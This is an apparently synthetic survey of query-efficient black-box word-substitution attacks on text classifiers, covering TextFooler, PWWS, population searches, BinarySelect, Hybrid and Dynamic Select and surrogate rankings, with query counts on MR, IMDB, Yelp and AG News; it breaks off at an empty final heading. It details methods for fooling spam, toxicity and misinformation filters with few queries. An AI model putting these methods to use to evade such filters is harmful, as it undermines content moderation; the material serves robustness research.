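# Query-efficient black-box attacks on text classifiers: word importance, surrogate models and dataset priors

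## What a black-box text attack is and where its queries go

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters and systems that flag toxic comments, detect fake news or separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. An adversarial attack changes a few words of a text so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still label it correctly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the classifier's inner workings and learns about it only by sending it texts and reading the outputs. Each text sent, together with its output, counts as one query.

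Researchers began publishing black-box attacks of this kind on text around 2018. The early methods often used hundreds of queries on a single text, and the least efficient used tens of thousands. Much of the research since then has focused on getting the same result with fewer queries.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical case. A neural network trained on film reviews correctly labelled this sentence as negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The attack replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The network then labelled the sentence positive, although it still expressed the same opinion of the film.

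### The classifier, the attacker and the altered text

*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats a classifier as a function F that maps a text x to a label y from a finite set. Most classifiers compute a probability for each label and return the most probable one. If F classifies x correctly, so that F(x) = y, an adversarial example is an altered text x′ that stays close to x but for which F(x′) ≠ y. Jin and colleagues write the closeness condition as Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim scores how similar two texts are in meaning and grammar, and ε is a threshold that the attacker fixes in advance.

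Without that condition the problem would be trivial, since anyone can change a label by writing a different text. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that identifies gender. Changing "she" to "he" may well change the model's answer, but it also changes the correct answer, so the attack is not valid.

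An attacker can alter characters, words or whole sentences. Most published attacks swap words, partly because a spelling checker in front of the classifier removes many character-level changes. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. A white-box attacker has the victim model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show directly how the output responds to each word. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), the black-box attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit inputs and read outputs.

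How much the attacker learns from a query depends on what the classifier returns. In the soft-label setting, the attacker receives a probability score for each class. If a synonym lowers the score of the correct label from 0.97 to 0.81, the attacker learns that the substitution helps, even though the predicted label hasn't changed. In the hard-label setting, the attacker receives only the predicted class and learns almost nothing from the same query. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, consider the hard-label setting more practical because most real interfaces don't return scores. The attacks that shaped the field nevertheless all rely on them.

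### Candidate sets and the search space

Before sending any queries, the attacker chooses a candidate set for each word, made up of the words that may replace it. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, starts from word vectors built so that synonyms lie close together. It takes up to 50 nearest neighbours of the original word, with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and discards those with a different part of speech. It then uses a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors, to compare the altered sentence with the sentence before the swap, and drops candidates that change the meaning too much. All of these filters run on the attacker's own machine and use no queries.

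Other attacks take their candidate words from different sources. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) use synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Their attack, PWWS, can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another, if the new name does not occur in texts of the correct class. Zang and colleagues use HowNet, which annotates over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 minimal units of meaning, and treat words with matching annotations as interchangeable. HowNet gives them more substitutes than WordNet, which has no synonyms for many proper nouns.

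The search space consists of all the texts that an attacker can build from the candidate sets while respecting the constraints. If a text has W words and each has T substitutes, then each position offers T + 1 choices, the substitutes and the original word. The choices multiply, which gives

(T + 1) × (T + 1) × … × (T + 1) = (T + 1)^W

possible texts, one of which is the unaltered original. A sentence of 20 words with five substitutes each already yields 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion. For a review of 200 words with 30 substitutes each, the number has 299 digits. Real search spaces are smaller, because attacks leave words such as "the" and "when" alone and many words have no acceptable synonym, but nobody can search them exhaustively.

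The search space also affects how hard the attack is. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the same search algorithm in three search spaces against BERT, a pre-trained language model, fine-tuned on Yelp reviews. When the candidates were word-vector neighbours that met strict similarity thresholds, the attack fooled the model on 33.7% of texts and used 189 queries per success. The figures rose to 54.3% and 238 queries with WordNet candidates, and to 91.9% and 364 queries with HowNet candidates. Query counts should therefore be compared only within the same search space, but many early papers changed the space and the algorithm together.

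### Ranking the words, then replacing them

TextFooler narrows the search by splitting it into two stages. The first estimates word importance, meaning how much the victim model's decision depends on each word. For each word, the attack sends the victim model the text without that word and records how much the probability of the correct label falls. It then sorts the words by the size of the fall and removes function words from the list.

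In the second stage, the attack takes the most important word and tests each surviving candidate in its place. If any candidates flip the label, the attack stops and returns the one that keeps the sentence closest in meaning to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. If no candidate lowers the probability, the word stays unchanged, and the attack has used those queries without making progress. This procedure is called greedy because it takes the best available step each time and never revisits an earlier one.

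PWWS is also greedy, but it makes most of its queries before it decides the order in which to replace words. For each word, it makes one query with the word masked as unknown to measure the word's saliency, then queries every synonym to find the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. The word's score is that drop in probability multiplied by a weight that grows with its saliency. After scoring every word, PWWS inserts the chosen synonyms in descending order of score until the classifier's label changes. This extra testing lets it replace fewer words. Ren and colleagues report that, against a convolutional network on film reviews, PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, compared with 14.38% when the same synonyms were inserted in order of saliency alone.

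PWWS uses many queries. In the HowNet search space on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues measured 1,300 queries per success for PWWS, with a 95.1% success rate, and 344 for a ranking based on masking alone, with a 92.3% success rate. *BufferSearch* (2023) reports that PWWS uses six to ten times as many queries as the paper's own attack.

Ranking words by importance seems to matter most when an attacker wants to change few words. Jin and colleagues removed the ranking from TextFooler and replaced randomly chosen words instead, keeping the share of changed words constant. BERT classified 11.5% of short film reviews correctly after the full attack and 68.3% after the random version. On news items, the figures were 12.5% and 80.8%. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. On Yelp, with word-vector candidates, deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of texts with 189 queries, while a random order succeeded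 on 29.9% with only 61. Unlike Jin's experiment, Yoo's let the attack continue until it had tried every word, so it could compensate for a poor order by changing more of the text.

### Genetic and particle-swarm search

Another group of early attacks keeps a population of altered texts and improves them together. Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. Their attack makes 60 copies of the original, each with one random word replaced, and queries the victim model for the probability of the desired wrong label on each copy. Copies with higher probabilities are more likely to become parents. The attack builds each child by picking each word at random from one of two parents, then replaces one more word in the child. It repeats this process for up to 20 generations. On a sentiment classifier, the attack succeeded for 97% of reviews and changed 14.7%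 of the words on average.

Zang and colleagues adapted particle-swarm optimisation to text. Their swarm has 60 particles, each of which is a sentence. In every round, a particle may adopt words from the best sentence it has found so far and from the best sentence found by any particle. The probabilities of doing so change over time, so that the swarm explores widely at first and converges later. Random word replacements keep it from converging too early.

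Genetic search and particle swarm search can both undo a bad choice, which a greedy attack cannot, but they need many more queries. With 60 members, 20 generations and four candidates tested for each replacement, the genetic attack can reach about 4,800 candidate tests on one text. Against BERT on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues measured between 5,098 and 11,015 queries per success for genetic search, depending on the search space, and between 20,279 and 62,346 for the particle swarm. Deletion ranking needed between 189 and 364. The swarm's extra queries did find more adversarial examples, with a success rate of 74.9% against 54.3% for deletion ranking in the WordNet space. Genetic search used more queries in 11 of 15 comparisons than a wide beam search, a simpler method that carries the eight best partial solutions forward, and had a higher success rate in only one.

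### A simple account of the cost

For the two-stage greedy attack a rough formula gives the number of queries:

queries ≈ n + m × K

Here n is the number of words in the text, m is the number of words the attack changes, and K is the number of candidate replacements it tests for each changed word. The first term is the number of queries used to rank the words, one per word, and the second is the number used to test replacements. For a 200-word review with five changed words and 30 candidates for each, the attack uses 200 queries for ranking and 5 × 30 = 150 for replacement, a total of 350.

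The formula leaves out the single query for the original text and assumes that the attack changes every word it tries to replace. Five changes is also a low estimate for a strong victim model. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on long film reviews, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words. In a 200-word text, that would be about 12 changes, raising the estimate to 200 + 360 = 560 queries. Failed attacks use the most queries, reaching 200 + 6,000 = 6,200 when the attack tries to replace all 200 words without flipping the label.

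Other searches need many more queries. PWWS tests every candidate for every word before it changes anything, so with the same numbers it uses 200 + 6,000 queries for its ranking and five more for the replacements. A greedy search with no ranking, which tries every candidate at every position before each change, needs about 6,000 queries per change, or 30,000 for five changes.

Experiments by Yoo and colleagues support the first term. One variant ranked the words with gradients, which requires white-box access but avoids the deletion queries. On Yelp, it used 134, 144 and 175 fewer queries than deletion ranking in the three search spaces. Yelp reviews average about 152 words, so the saving is close to one query per word.

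Methods for reducing the number of queries differ mainly in which term of the formula they reduce. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) lowers n by deleting groups of words before single words. *Explain2Attack* (2020) instead ranks the words with a surrogate model, which the attacker can query freely in place of the victim model. This can reduce the ranking queries to zero, which would leave 150 of the 350 queries in the worked example. *BufferSearch* aims to reduce m × K by using the answers to earlier queries to skip unpromising candidates. A dataset prior, which consists of statistics on useful substitutions gathered beforehand from a body of text, can reduce both terms because it helps the attacker choose which words to change and which replacements to try first. Transfer attacks build the altered text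 entirely on surrogate models before giving it to the victim model, so they need hardly any queries. The formula does not fit the hard-label setting, where attackers usually start from a heavily altered text that already fools the victim model and use their queries to bring it back towards the original.

### The usual test sets

Four English datasets recur throughout the literature. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains complete film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. In all three, the task is to classify the text as positive or negative. In AG News, the task is to sort news items into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The datasets' average text lengths range from 20 to 215 words, which makes them convenient for studying how length affects the number of queries an attack needs.

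TextFooler is the usual baseline on these collections, and several groups have counted its queries. In the table, the 2019 counts come from Jin and colleagues, and the 2022 counts come from *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022). Both sets are for BERT. The most recent counts are averages from Guo and colleagues, who don't name the victim model.

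| Test set | Average length (words) | TextFooler queries, 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 166 | 115 | 110 |
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 342 | 255 |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 460 | 406 |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 706 | 733 |

The later counts are fairly close to each other and well below the original ones, except on AG News, where the 2022 figure is close to the 2019 figure. If a method is reported to halve TextFooler's queries, part of that reduction may therefore come from the choice of baseline figure.

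The 2026 query counts, compared with the text lengths, also suggest that TextFooler uses most of its queries on replacing words. If ranking takes one query per word, it accounts for about 18% of the total on MR, 17% on AG News, 37% on Yelp and 29% on IMDB, and replacement takes the rest. Ranking was the larger part in the worked example because that was an easy case, in which the attack succeeded after five changes. On average, replacement takes a larger share than it did there, and a ranking method that needed no queries would save TextFooler less than two fifths of its total.

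Attacks on longer documents take even more queries. Jin and colleagues recorded 4,403 queries per text against BERT on fake and genuine news articles averaging 885 words. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023), a comparison of attacks on misinformation classifiers, also found that the two tasks with long texts, hyperpartisan news and rumours, required many queries.

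### Why the number of queries matters

Guo and colleagues give two reasons why real query budgets are small: an attacker who uses a commercial service may have to pay for each query, and sending many queries risks exposure. A two-stage attack sends hundreds of near-copies of one text in quick succession, which an operator watching the traffic may notice. Services can also cap how much a user sends. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) argues that attacks designed without regard to queries will fail wherever such a limit exists, and *SEP-Attack* (2026) motivates transfer by the difficulty of making many queries in practice.

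Most people who run these attacks, however, are researchers testing their own models, and for them each query takes computing time. At 733 queries per text, testing one attack on one model with 1,000 IMDB reviews takes 733,000 runs of the victim model. Belde and colleagues point out that the computing needed grows with model size, which is hardest on groups without powerful graphics processors. They attack Llama 3, among other models, and *PivotAttack* (2026) tests hard-label attacks with a limited number of queries on the language models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. Speed also matters for adversarial training, a defence that adds altered texts to a model's training data and needs them in bulk. Yoo and colleagues suggest that a faster attack may be preferable for this purpose even if it succeeds less often.

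### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack turns into errors. Belde and colleagues compute it from the victim model's accuracy before and after:

attack success rate = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) ÷ original accuracy

TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, an attack success rate of (86.0 − 11.5) ÷ 86.0, or about 87%. Dividing by the original accuracy excludes texts that the model misclassified before the attack.

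The perturbation rate is the percentage of words an attack changes, an imperfect measure of how noticeable the attack is. On MR, TextFooler's rate against BERT was 16.7%, or about three words in a 20-word sentence. An attack can keep its query count low by giving up early or by changing words recklessly, so the count means little without the success rate and the perturbation rate. *Explain2Attack* combines success and query count in a measure called query efficiency, the drop in accuracy divided by the average number of queries. In the original 2019 figures, TextFooler removed about 0.45 percentage points of accuracy per query on MR and about 0.07 on IMDB.

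Researchers fix a query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may use on one text, and count the successes within it, because averages do not show what an attacker with a hard limit can achieve. Guo and colleagues set three budgets for each test set, guided by TextFooler's average use. On MR, with BERT as the victim model, TextFooler succeeded on 14% of texts with 50 queries, 52% with 100 and 73% with 150. The rate at 50 queries is low because ranking the words in a 20-word sentence takes 20 queries, and the remaining 30 may barely cover the candidates for one word. On IMDB, the rates were 40% with 400 queries, 66% with 700 and 75% with 1,000.

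The best method can depend on the query budget. Yoo and colleagues plotted success against the number of queries allowed. At the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order succeeded more often than deletion ranking, because it started replacing words immediately. Deletion ranking soon did better as the budget grew. On Yelp and MR, the slower greedy and beam searches did better than both when given enough queries.

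## Finding important words by deleting words and groups of words

Deletion ranking, the first stage of TextFooler and of most other soft-label attacks, gives every word a score. For a text X with correct label Y, the deletion score of a word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where F_Y is the probability that the victim model gives to Y. If a review has a 0.92 probability of being positive, and 0.71 without the word "charming", then "charming" scores 0.21. A negative score means that the word pulled the model away from the correct label.

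Jin and colleagues add a term when deleting the word changes the predicted label from Y to some other label Z:

I(w) = (F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)) + (F_Z(X without w) − F_Z(X))

With only two labels, the extra term never changes the order of the words. The two probabilities add up to one, so the term doubles the score of any deletion that flips the label, and such a deletion already lowers the correct label's probability more than any deletion that doesn't. With more labels, the term can change the order. For example, a model might rate a news item 50% world, 30% business and 10% for each of the other two topics. Deleting "tariffs" gives 42% world and 46% business, which changes the label. Deleting "minister" gives 36% world and 34% business, which leaves the label unchanged. The plain score ranks "minister" first, with 0.14 against 0.08 for "tariffs". The extra term raises the score for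 "tariffs" to 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.24, which ranks it first instead.

### Masking and weighting

Some attacks replace a word with a neutral symbol instead of deleting it. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) uses the mask symbol, the blank that BERT was trained to fill in, and measures the change in the logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. It then ranks the words by this change and considers only a fixed percentage of them from the top. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes other attacks that score a word by splitting the document into the parts before and after it.

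The choice between deleting and masking seems to matter little. Yoo and colleagues found the two about equally good across all their tasks. Both also matched or beat a gradient ranking in 12 of 15 comparisons, so lacking access to gradients raises the number of queries an attacker needs more than it lowers the success rate. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) still tests masking, alongside LIME, an explanation method that queries many altered versions of a text and fits a simple model to the answers.

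PWWS multiplies a synonym's effect by the softmax of the word's saliency. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, each proportional to e raised to the number. Because saliencies are differences between probabilities, the weights are fairly even. A word with a saliency of 0.5 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero, so the ranking depends mostly on the synonym's measured effect. Yoo and colleagues question whether ranking words this way is worth the queries. PWWS made more queries than a greedy search with no ranking in 8 of their 15 experiments, and on average the greedy search succeeded slightly more often.

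### Objections to deletion scores

Deleting a word usually leaves broken text, and a classifier trained on whole sentences has seen little text like that. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) objects to importance scores based on deletion because the model might have classified the same broken text differently if it had been trained on such text. In the experiments in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), repeatedly removing the least important word often left a single word, meaningless to a human reader, on which the model was still confident of its original prediction.

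Broken text can also inflate the scores of words that carry no meaning. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), replacing words with zeros gave high scores to punctuation and to the word "to". The paper proposes input marginalization instead, which fills the gap with plausible words and averages the model's predictions. *Double Trouble* (2021) found that the ten likeliest words from BERT gave nearly the same result as the full set. An attacker would still need ten queries per word, or 2,000 for a 200-word review, which is more than a typical TextFooler attack uses in total.

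The methods in these papers are meant to explain a model's decision, which is a stricter goal than an attacker needs. A poor explanation is good enough for an attack if replacing words in the order it gives changes the label reasonably soon. A bigger problem for an attacker is that deletion measures the effect of removing a word, while the attack replaces it with a synonym. A word can have a high score even if none of its synonyms changes the model's output.

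Importance scores also become outdated as the attack changes the text. TextFooler ranks the words once, on the original text, and keeps that order throughout. Suppose a review complains of "an awful script and a dreadful cast". If either adjective is deleted, the other still shows that the review is negative, so both may score low. Once the attack has replaced "awful", the label may depend heavily on "dreadful", but the ranking still uses the old score. *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (2019) found a similar effect in translation, where scores from erasing one word at a time generalised poorly to erasing two or more. *HQA-Attack* (2024) criticises hard-label attacks on the same grounds when they put original words back in an order fixed beforehand.

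Experiments by Yoo and colleagues give a rough idea of how many more words an attack changes when it ranks words by deletion. Against BERT on Yelp, with word-vector candidates, the attack with deletion ranking changed 6.85% of the words. PWWS, which tests every synonym once before ranking, changed 4.36%, and greedy search, which tests them all again after every change, changed 3.41%. The difference between deletion ranking and PWWS comes mostly from measuring synonyms instead of deletions. Greedy search changed about one word in a hundred fewer than PWWS, probably because it updates the scores after each change, but this raised the average from 259 queries per success to 810.

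### Skipping words by part of speech

*FastWordBug* (Goodman, Lv and Wang, 2020) reduces the number of queries needed to rank words by learning which parts of speech tend to matter. It deletes each word in turn from 200 sample texts, notes the part of speech of the highest-scoring word in each text, and turns the counts into a weight for each part of speech. For a new text, the attack queries the model on each sentence separately and sorts the sentences by the model's confidence. From the sorted sentences, it keeps only words whose part of speech has a weight above a threshold, which takes no queries. It then misspells the remaining words in turn, trying four edits on each: swapping two letters, replacing one, deleting one and inserting one.

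On IMDB, with a convolutional network as the victim model, FastWordBug used 232 queries per text, compared with 608 for DeepWordBug and 552 for TextBugger, two earlier attacks that score words by querying the model. With the same share of words changed, FastWordBug lowered accuracy from 87% to 13%, while DeepWordBug lowered it to 34% and TextBugger to 16.5%. On the much shorter AG News items, FastWordBug saved only about 8 queries over TextBugger, using 62 instead of 70.

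If the attacker learns the weights from the victim model, 200 sample texts take about 40,000 queries, because the IMDB reviews here average nearly 200 words. That adds about 200 queries for each of the 200 reviews in the experiment, though it would add far fewer per text for an attacker with thousands of texts. The reported averages seem to exclude these queries. The method also depends on misspelling. In one example against a commercial sentiment service, the attack turned "not" into "nt" and "but" into "bt". A synonym attack can't change these words because they have no synonyms.

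### BinarySelect

A different saving comes from deleting many words with one query. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, adapt binary search, the method of finding an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Their procedure for finding an important word is as follows:

1. Cut the text into two halves.
2. Query the model with the left half removed, then with the right half removed.
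3. Keep the half whose removal lowers the correct label's probability more.
4. Cut that half in two and repeat until one word remains.

The rest of the text stays in place throughout, so a query in the last round differs from the original by one word. A text of n words needs about log2(n) rounds of two queries each, or 2 log2(n) queries in total. For 215 words, the average length of an IMDB review, that is about 16 queries, compared with 215 for deletion ranking. Ghosh and Rusert measured 17.2 queries.

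One example is the 16-word positive review "The plot is thin and the jokes are old but the lead actor is simply wonderful". The probabilities in this example are invented. The model initially gives the positive label a probability of 0.90.

| Words split | Probability without left half | Probability without right half | Half kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 13–16 |
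| 13–16 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 16, "wonderful" |

The search finds "wonderful" in 8 queries instead of 16. It works because the decisive word has its half almost to itself.

The sentence "The dull first act hides a brilliant story and the music and cast are pretty good" also has 16 words and is also classified as positive with probability 0.90. Deleting "brilliant" alone would lower the probability to 0.60, and deleting "good" alone would lower it to 0.75, so a one-word-at-a-time ranking puts "brilliant" first. Removing the left half deletes both "brilliant" and "dull", whose effects nearly cancel, so the probability only falls to 0.86. Removing the right half lowers it to 0.70. BinarySelect therefore searches the right half and ends at "good". The attack then uses queries to test synonyms for "good", even though "brilliant" has more influence on the classification.

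To find more words, the method keeps every measured segment in a tree and resumes from the unexplored segment with the lowest probability. In the example this is probably the left half, so the search would reach "brilliant" on its second attempt, after six more queries. The search can miss an important word more easily in a longer text. Ghosh and Rusert compared the two rankings on 1,000 IMDB reviews and found that the word with the highest deletion score was not among BinarySelect's first ten in 583 of them. Ten randomly chosen words did not include it in 921. On AG News the figures were 255 and 647. These disagreements are not always errors, because deleting a group can reveal words like "awful" and "dreadful" that affect the classification only when deleted together.

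With the tree, later words take fewer queries to find. Finding ten words in an IMDB review took 57 queries in total. But deletion ranking scores every word in its first pass and then needs no more queries to rank them, while BinarySelect needs more for each new word. If an attack has to explore the whole text, BinarySelect needs nearly 2n queries for n words, since it measures all the groups as well as all the words. For the 16-word reviews, that is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 30.

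### When BinarySelect saves queries

Ghosh and Rusert tested both methods in an attack that replaces at most 15 words with WordNet synonyms. Against BERT on Yelp, deletion ranking used 222 queries per text, while BinarySelect used 150, or 32% fewer. The attack was less effective with BinarySelect, reducing BERT's accuracy to 52.6%, compared with 47.2% with deletion ranking.

BinarySelect did better on Yelp than on IMDB or AG News. On IMDB, it cut the number of queries against BERT by 45%, from 317 to 173, but the attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 70.0% instead of 54.4%. On AG News, it saved no queries, using 127 instead of 125.

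The limit of 15 words matters as much as the dataset. Without a limit, BinarySelect needed more queries than deletion ranking to attack BERT on both collections of long reviews (415 versus 372 on Yelp, and 746 versus 578 on IMDB). It needed more than twice as many queries as deletion ranking to attack an older recurrent network on Yelp (421 versus 196).

It is fairer to let BinarySelect change more words and compare the attacks at a similar number of queries. On Yelp, BinarySelect with a limit of 30 words used 220 queries and left BERT at 33.6% accuracy, while deletion ranking with a limit of 15 used 222 and left it at 47.2%. On IMDB, BinarySelect with a limit of 30 words lowered accuracy as much as deletion ranking with a limit of 15, using 268 queries instead of 317. BinarySelect is therefore much more useful to an attacker who will accept a more heavily altered text than to one who wants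 few changes.

Ghosh and Rusert also tried to pick the better method for each text. An attacker who knew in advance how many words each review needed changed could use BinarySelect for reviews needing 30 changes or fewer and deletion ranking for the rest. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this would have taken 341 queries on IMDB, compared with 407 for deletion ranking alone and 526 for BinarySelect alone. No attacker has that knowledge, so they used the model's confidence in the original text as a partial stand-in. The best version took 419 queries, more than deletion ranking alone.

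### More parts, thresholds and length bins

Belde and colleagues propose N-nary Select as a more practical combination. It cuts the text into N parts, removes each in turn, and continues inside the part that matters most. With N = 2 it is BinarySelect, and with N equal to the number of words it is ordinary deletion ranking, which they call GreedySelect.

Finding one word in a text of n words takes about N × log_N(n) queries, because each of the log_N(n) rounds uses N queries. For a text of 216 words, this gives 15.5 queries with N = 2, 14.7 with N = 3 and 18 with N = 6. Using more parts reduces the number of rounds but adds queries to each, and three is the whole number that minimizes the total. The measured averages for complete attacks on DistilBERT follow the same pattern. On IMDB, they were 504 queries with two parts, 475 with three, 585 with six and 747 with 24. GreedySelect needed only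 433, though, because it doesn't use queries on groups.

Hybrid Select deletes groups of words first, then single words. It splits the text until the current segment is shorter than a threshold t, then deletes the words in that segment one by one. Belde and colleagues set t at 10% of the text. In a 200-word review, t is 20 words, and splitting into three parts each round (N = 3) shrinks the segments to about 67, 22 and 7 words. The three rounds take nine queries, and the single words take about seven more. Raising t to 20% or higher generally increased the query count on IMDB.

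Sentence-level Hybrid Select first splits the text into sentences. It removes each sentence in turn, picks the most important one, and searches inside it, splitting it further if it is longer than the threshold. This partly answers the objection about broken text, because a review with one sentence missing still reads like a review.

Dynamic Select chooses N based on the length of the text. Belde and colleagues divide a separate validation set into five length bins and record which N needs the fewest queries in each. For IMDB, they chose N = 3 for texts up to 600 words, N = 2 from 600 to 800, and N = 6 above that. For AG News, they chose N = 2 in every bin. Most IMDB reviews fall into the bins with N = 3, so Dynamic Select needs nearly the same number of queries on IMDB as plain three-way splitting. Belde and colleagues also combine Dynamic Select with Hybrid Select, using the chosen N until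 the threshold is reached.

### What the combined methods save

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports a saving of up to 25.82% in queries, and the introduction gives the example of a fall from 484 queries to 362, or about 25%. The example compares BinarySelect (484) with Sentence-level Hybrid Select (362) against DistilBERT on IMDB. GreedySelect, the ordinary method, took 425 queries in the same test, so Sentence-level Hybrid Select saved about 15% compared with it. All three attacks succeeded on 98% or 99% of the texts. The test set no limit on the number of changed words, and BinarySelect does badly under that condition.

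The choice of baseline makes a similar difference across the six victim models tested on IMDB. When the average query counts for the six models are added together, the sentence-level method with N = 6 used 25.6% fewer queries than BinarySelect but only 11.6% fewer than GreedySelect.

The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with the success rate in brackets, for four of the tests by Belde and colleagues. DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT, and Llama 3 is a large language model from Meta.

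| Method | DistilBERT, IMDB | DeBERTa, Yelp | Llama 3, IMDB | Llama 3, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedySelect | 425 (99%) | 462 (95%) | 430 (98%) | 155 (67%) |
| BinarySelect | 484 (98%) | 467 (98%) | 547 (98%) | 184 (66%) |
| N-nary, N = 3 | 461 (98%) | 469 (95%) | 492 (100%) | 176 (66%) |
| Hybrid, N = 3 | 392 (98%) | 497 (96%) | 427 (100%) | 152 (66%) |
| Sentence-level Hybrid, N = 3 | 362 (98%) | 511 (96%) | 454 (97%) | 175 (66%) |
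| Dynamic | 456 (98%) | 525 (96%) | 497 (98%) | 176 (66%) |
| Dynamic + Hybrid | 395 (99%) | 462 (96%) | 415 (98%) | 151 (66%) |

Against DeBERTa on Yelp, none of the new methods in the table used fewer queries than GreedySelect. The sentence-level method with N = 2, which is not in the table, used 403 queries, 13% fewer than GreedySelect. With N = 6 it used 639, so an attacker who had to guess N could easily use more queries than with GreedySelect, the simplest method. Against GPT-2 on Yelp, GreedySelect used 355 queries, fewer than any of the alternatives.

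Splitting by sentence also fails when texts have few sentences. On AG News it needed more queries than GreedySelect against all six models, while the word-level Hybrid with N = 3 saved between 3 and 19 queries. On single-sentence film reviews, the word-level version needed 38 queries against DistilBERT, compared with 50 for GreedySelect, a saving of 24% but only 12 queries.

The biggest gain was for GPT-2 on IMDB, where the sentence-level method with N = 6 reduced the number of queries from 593 to 428 and raised the success rate from 90% to 98%. The combination of Dynamic and Hybrid Select had a success rate of only 69% on the same test.

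For Llama 3, the largest model in the study, the best method used only about 3% fewer queries: 415 instead of 430 on IMDB and 151 instead of 155 on AG News. It also changed 9% of the words on IMDB, compared with 7% for GreedySelect.

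## Ranking words with a surrogate model trained on other data

All the rankings described so far come from querying the victim model about the text under attack. An attacker can also learn in advance which words usually matter. For example, almost any sentiment classifier treats "dreadful" as evidence of a negative review. Labelled reviews are easy to obtain, and a surrogate model trained on them can rank the words of a new text without querying the victim model.

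### How Explain2Attack learns which words matter

*Explain2Attack* keeps TextFooler's replacement stage but takes its ranking from a neural network called a selector. The attacker first picks a labelled dataset that resembles the victim model's. Against a classifier of film reviews, this might be Yelp's reviews of businesses. The selector then trains alongside a second network, a classifier:

1. The selector reads a text and gives each word a score.
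2. It draws k words, favouring those with high scores.
3. The classifier receives only those k words, with the rest blanked out, and predicts the label.
4. Training adjusts both networks to improve the prediction.

After training, the attacker discards the classifier. During an attack, the selector runs once on the text, and the attack sorts the words by their scores without sampling any.

The method comes from Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, who designed it to explain the decisions of existing models. They look for the set of k words, X_S, that has the highest mutual information with the label Y:

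I(X_S; Y) = E[log (p(X_S, Y) / (p(X_S) p(Y)))]

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If half of all reviews are positive, someone who hasn't read a review has one bit of uncertainty about its label. If 90% of the reviews containing certain words are positive, seeing those words leaves 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53. A word like "film", which is equally common in positive and negative reviews, doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

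Computing the mutual information for every set of words is infeasible, since a 200-word text contains about 22 quadrillion sets of ten. Chen and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the mutual information equals the average of log P(Y | X_S), so the best words are those that best predict the label. The true probability P is unknown, so they use the classifier's prediction instead. This substitution cannot raise the average, so training raises a lower bound on the mutual information.

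Drawing words causes another difficulty. Neural networks learn by following gradients, and an all-or-nothing choice of a word has no useful gradient. The Gumbel-Softmax method replaces it with a soft choice that gives word i the weight

C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j) / τ)

where p_i is the selector's probability for the word, G_i is random noise and τ is a setting called the temperature. The noise gives less likely words an occasional chance to win. The temperature controls how close the result is to a hard choice. Suppose that three words have totals of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 after adding the noise. With τ = 1, their weights are 0.54, 0.33 and 0.13. With τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues use, the first word gets more than 0.99. They make k such draws, keep each word's largest weight, and multiply the word's vector by it before passing it to the classifier.

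The selector was tested on a convolutional network that classifies IMDB reviews, which averaged 231 words. When all but the ten words the selector chose from each review were blanked out, the network gave the same label as before for over 90% of reviews.

Explain2Attack changes Chen and colleagues' method by training the selector on the labels in the other dataset, rather than on the outputs of the model to be explained. The selector therefore learns which words reveal a reviewer's opinion, but learns nothing about the victim model.

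### Why Explain2Attack saves so little

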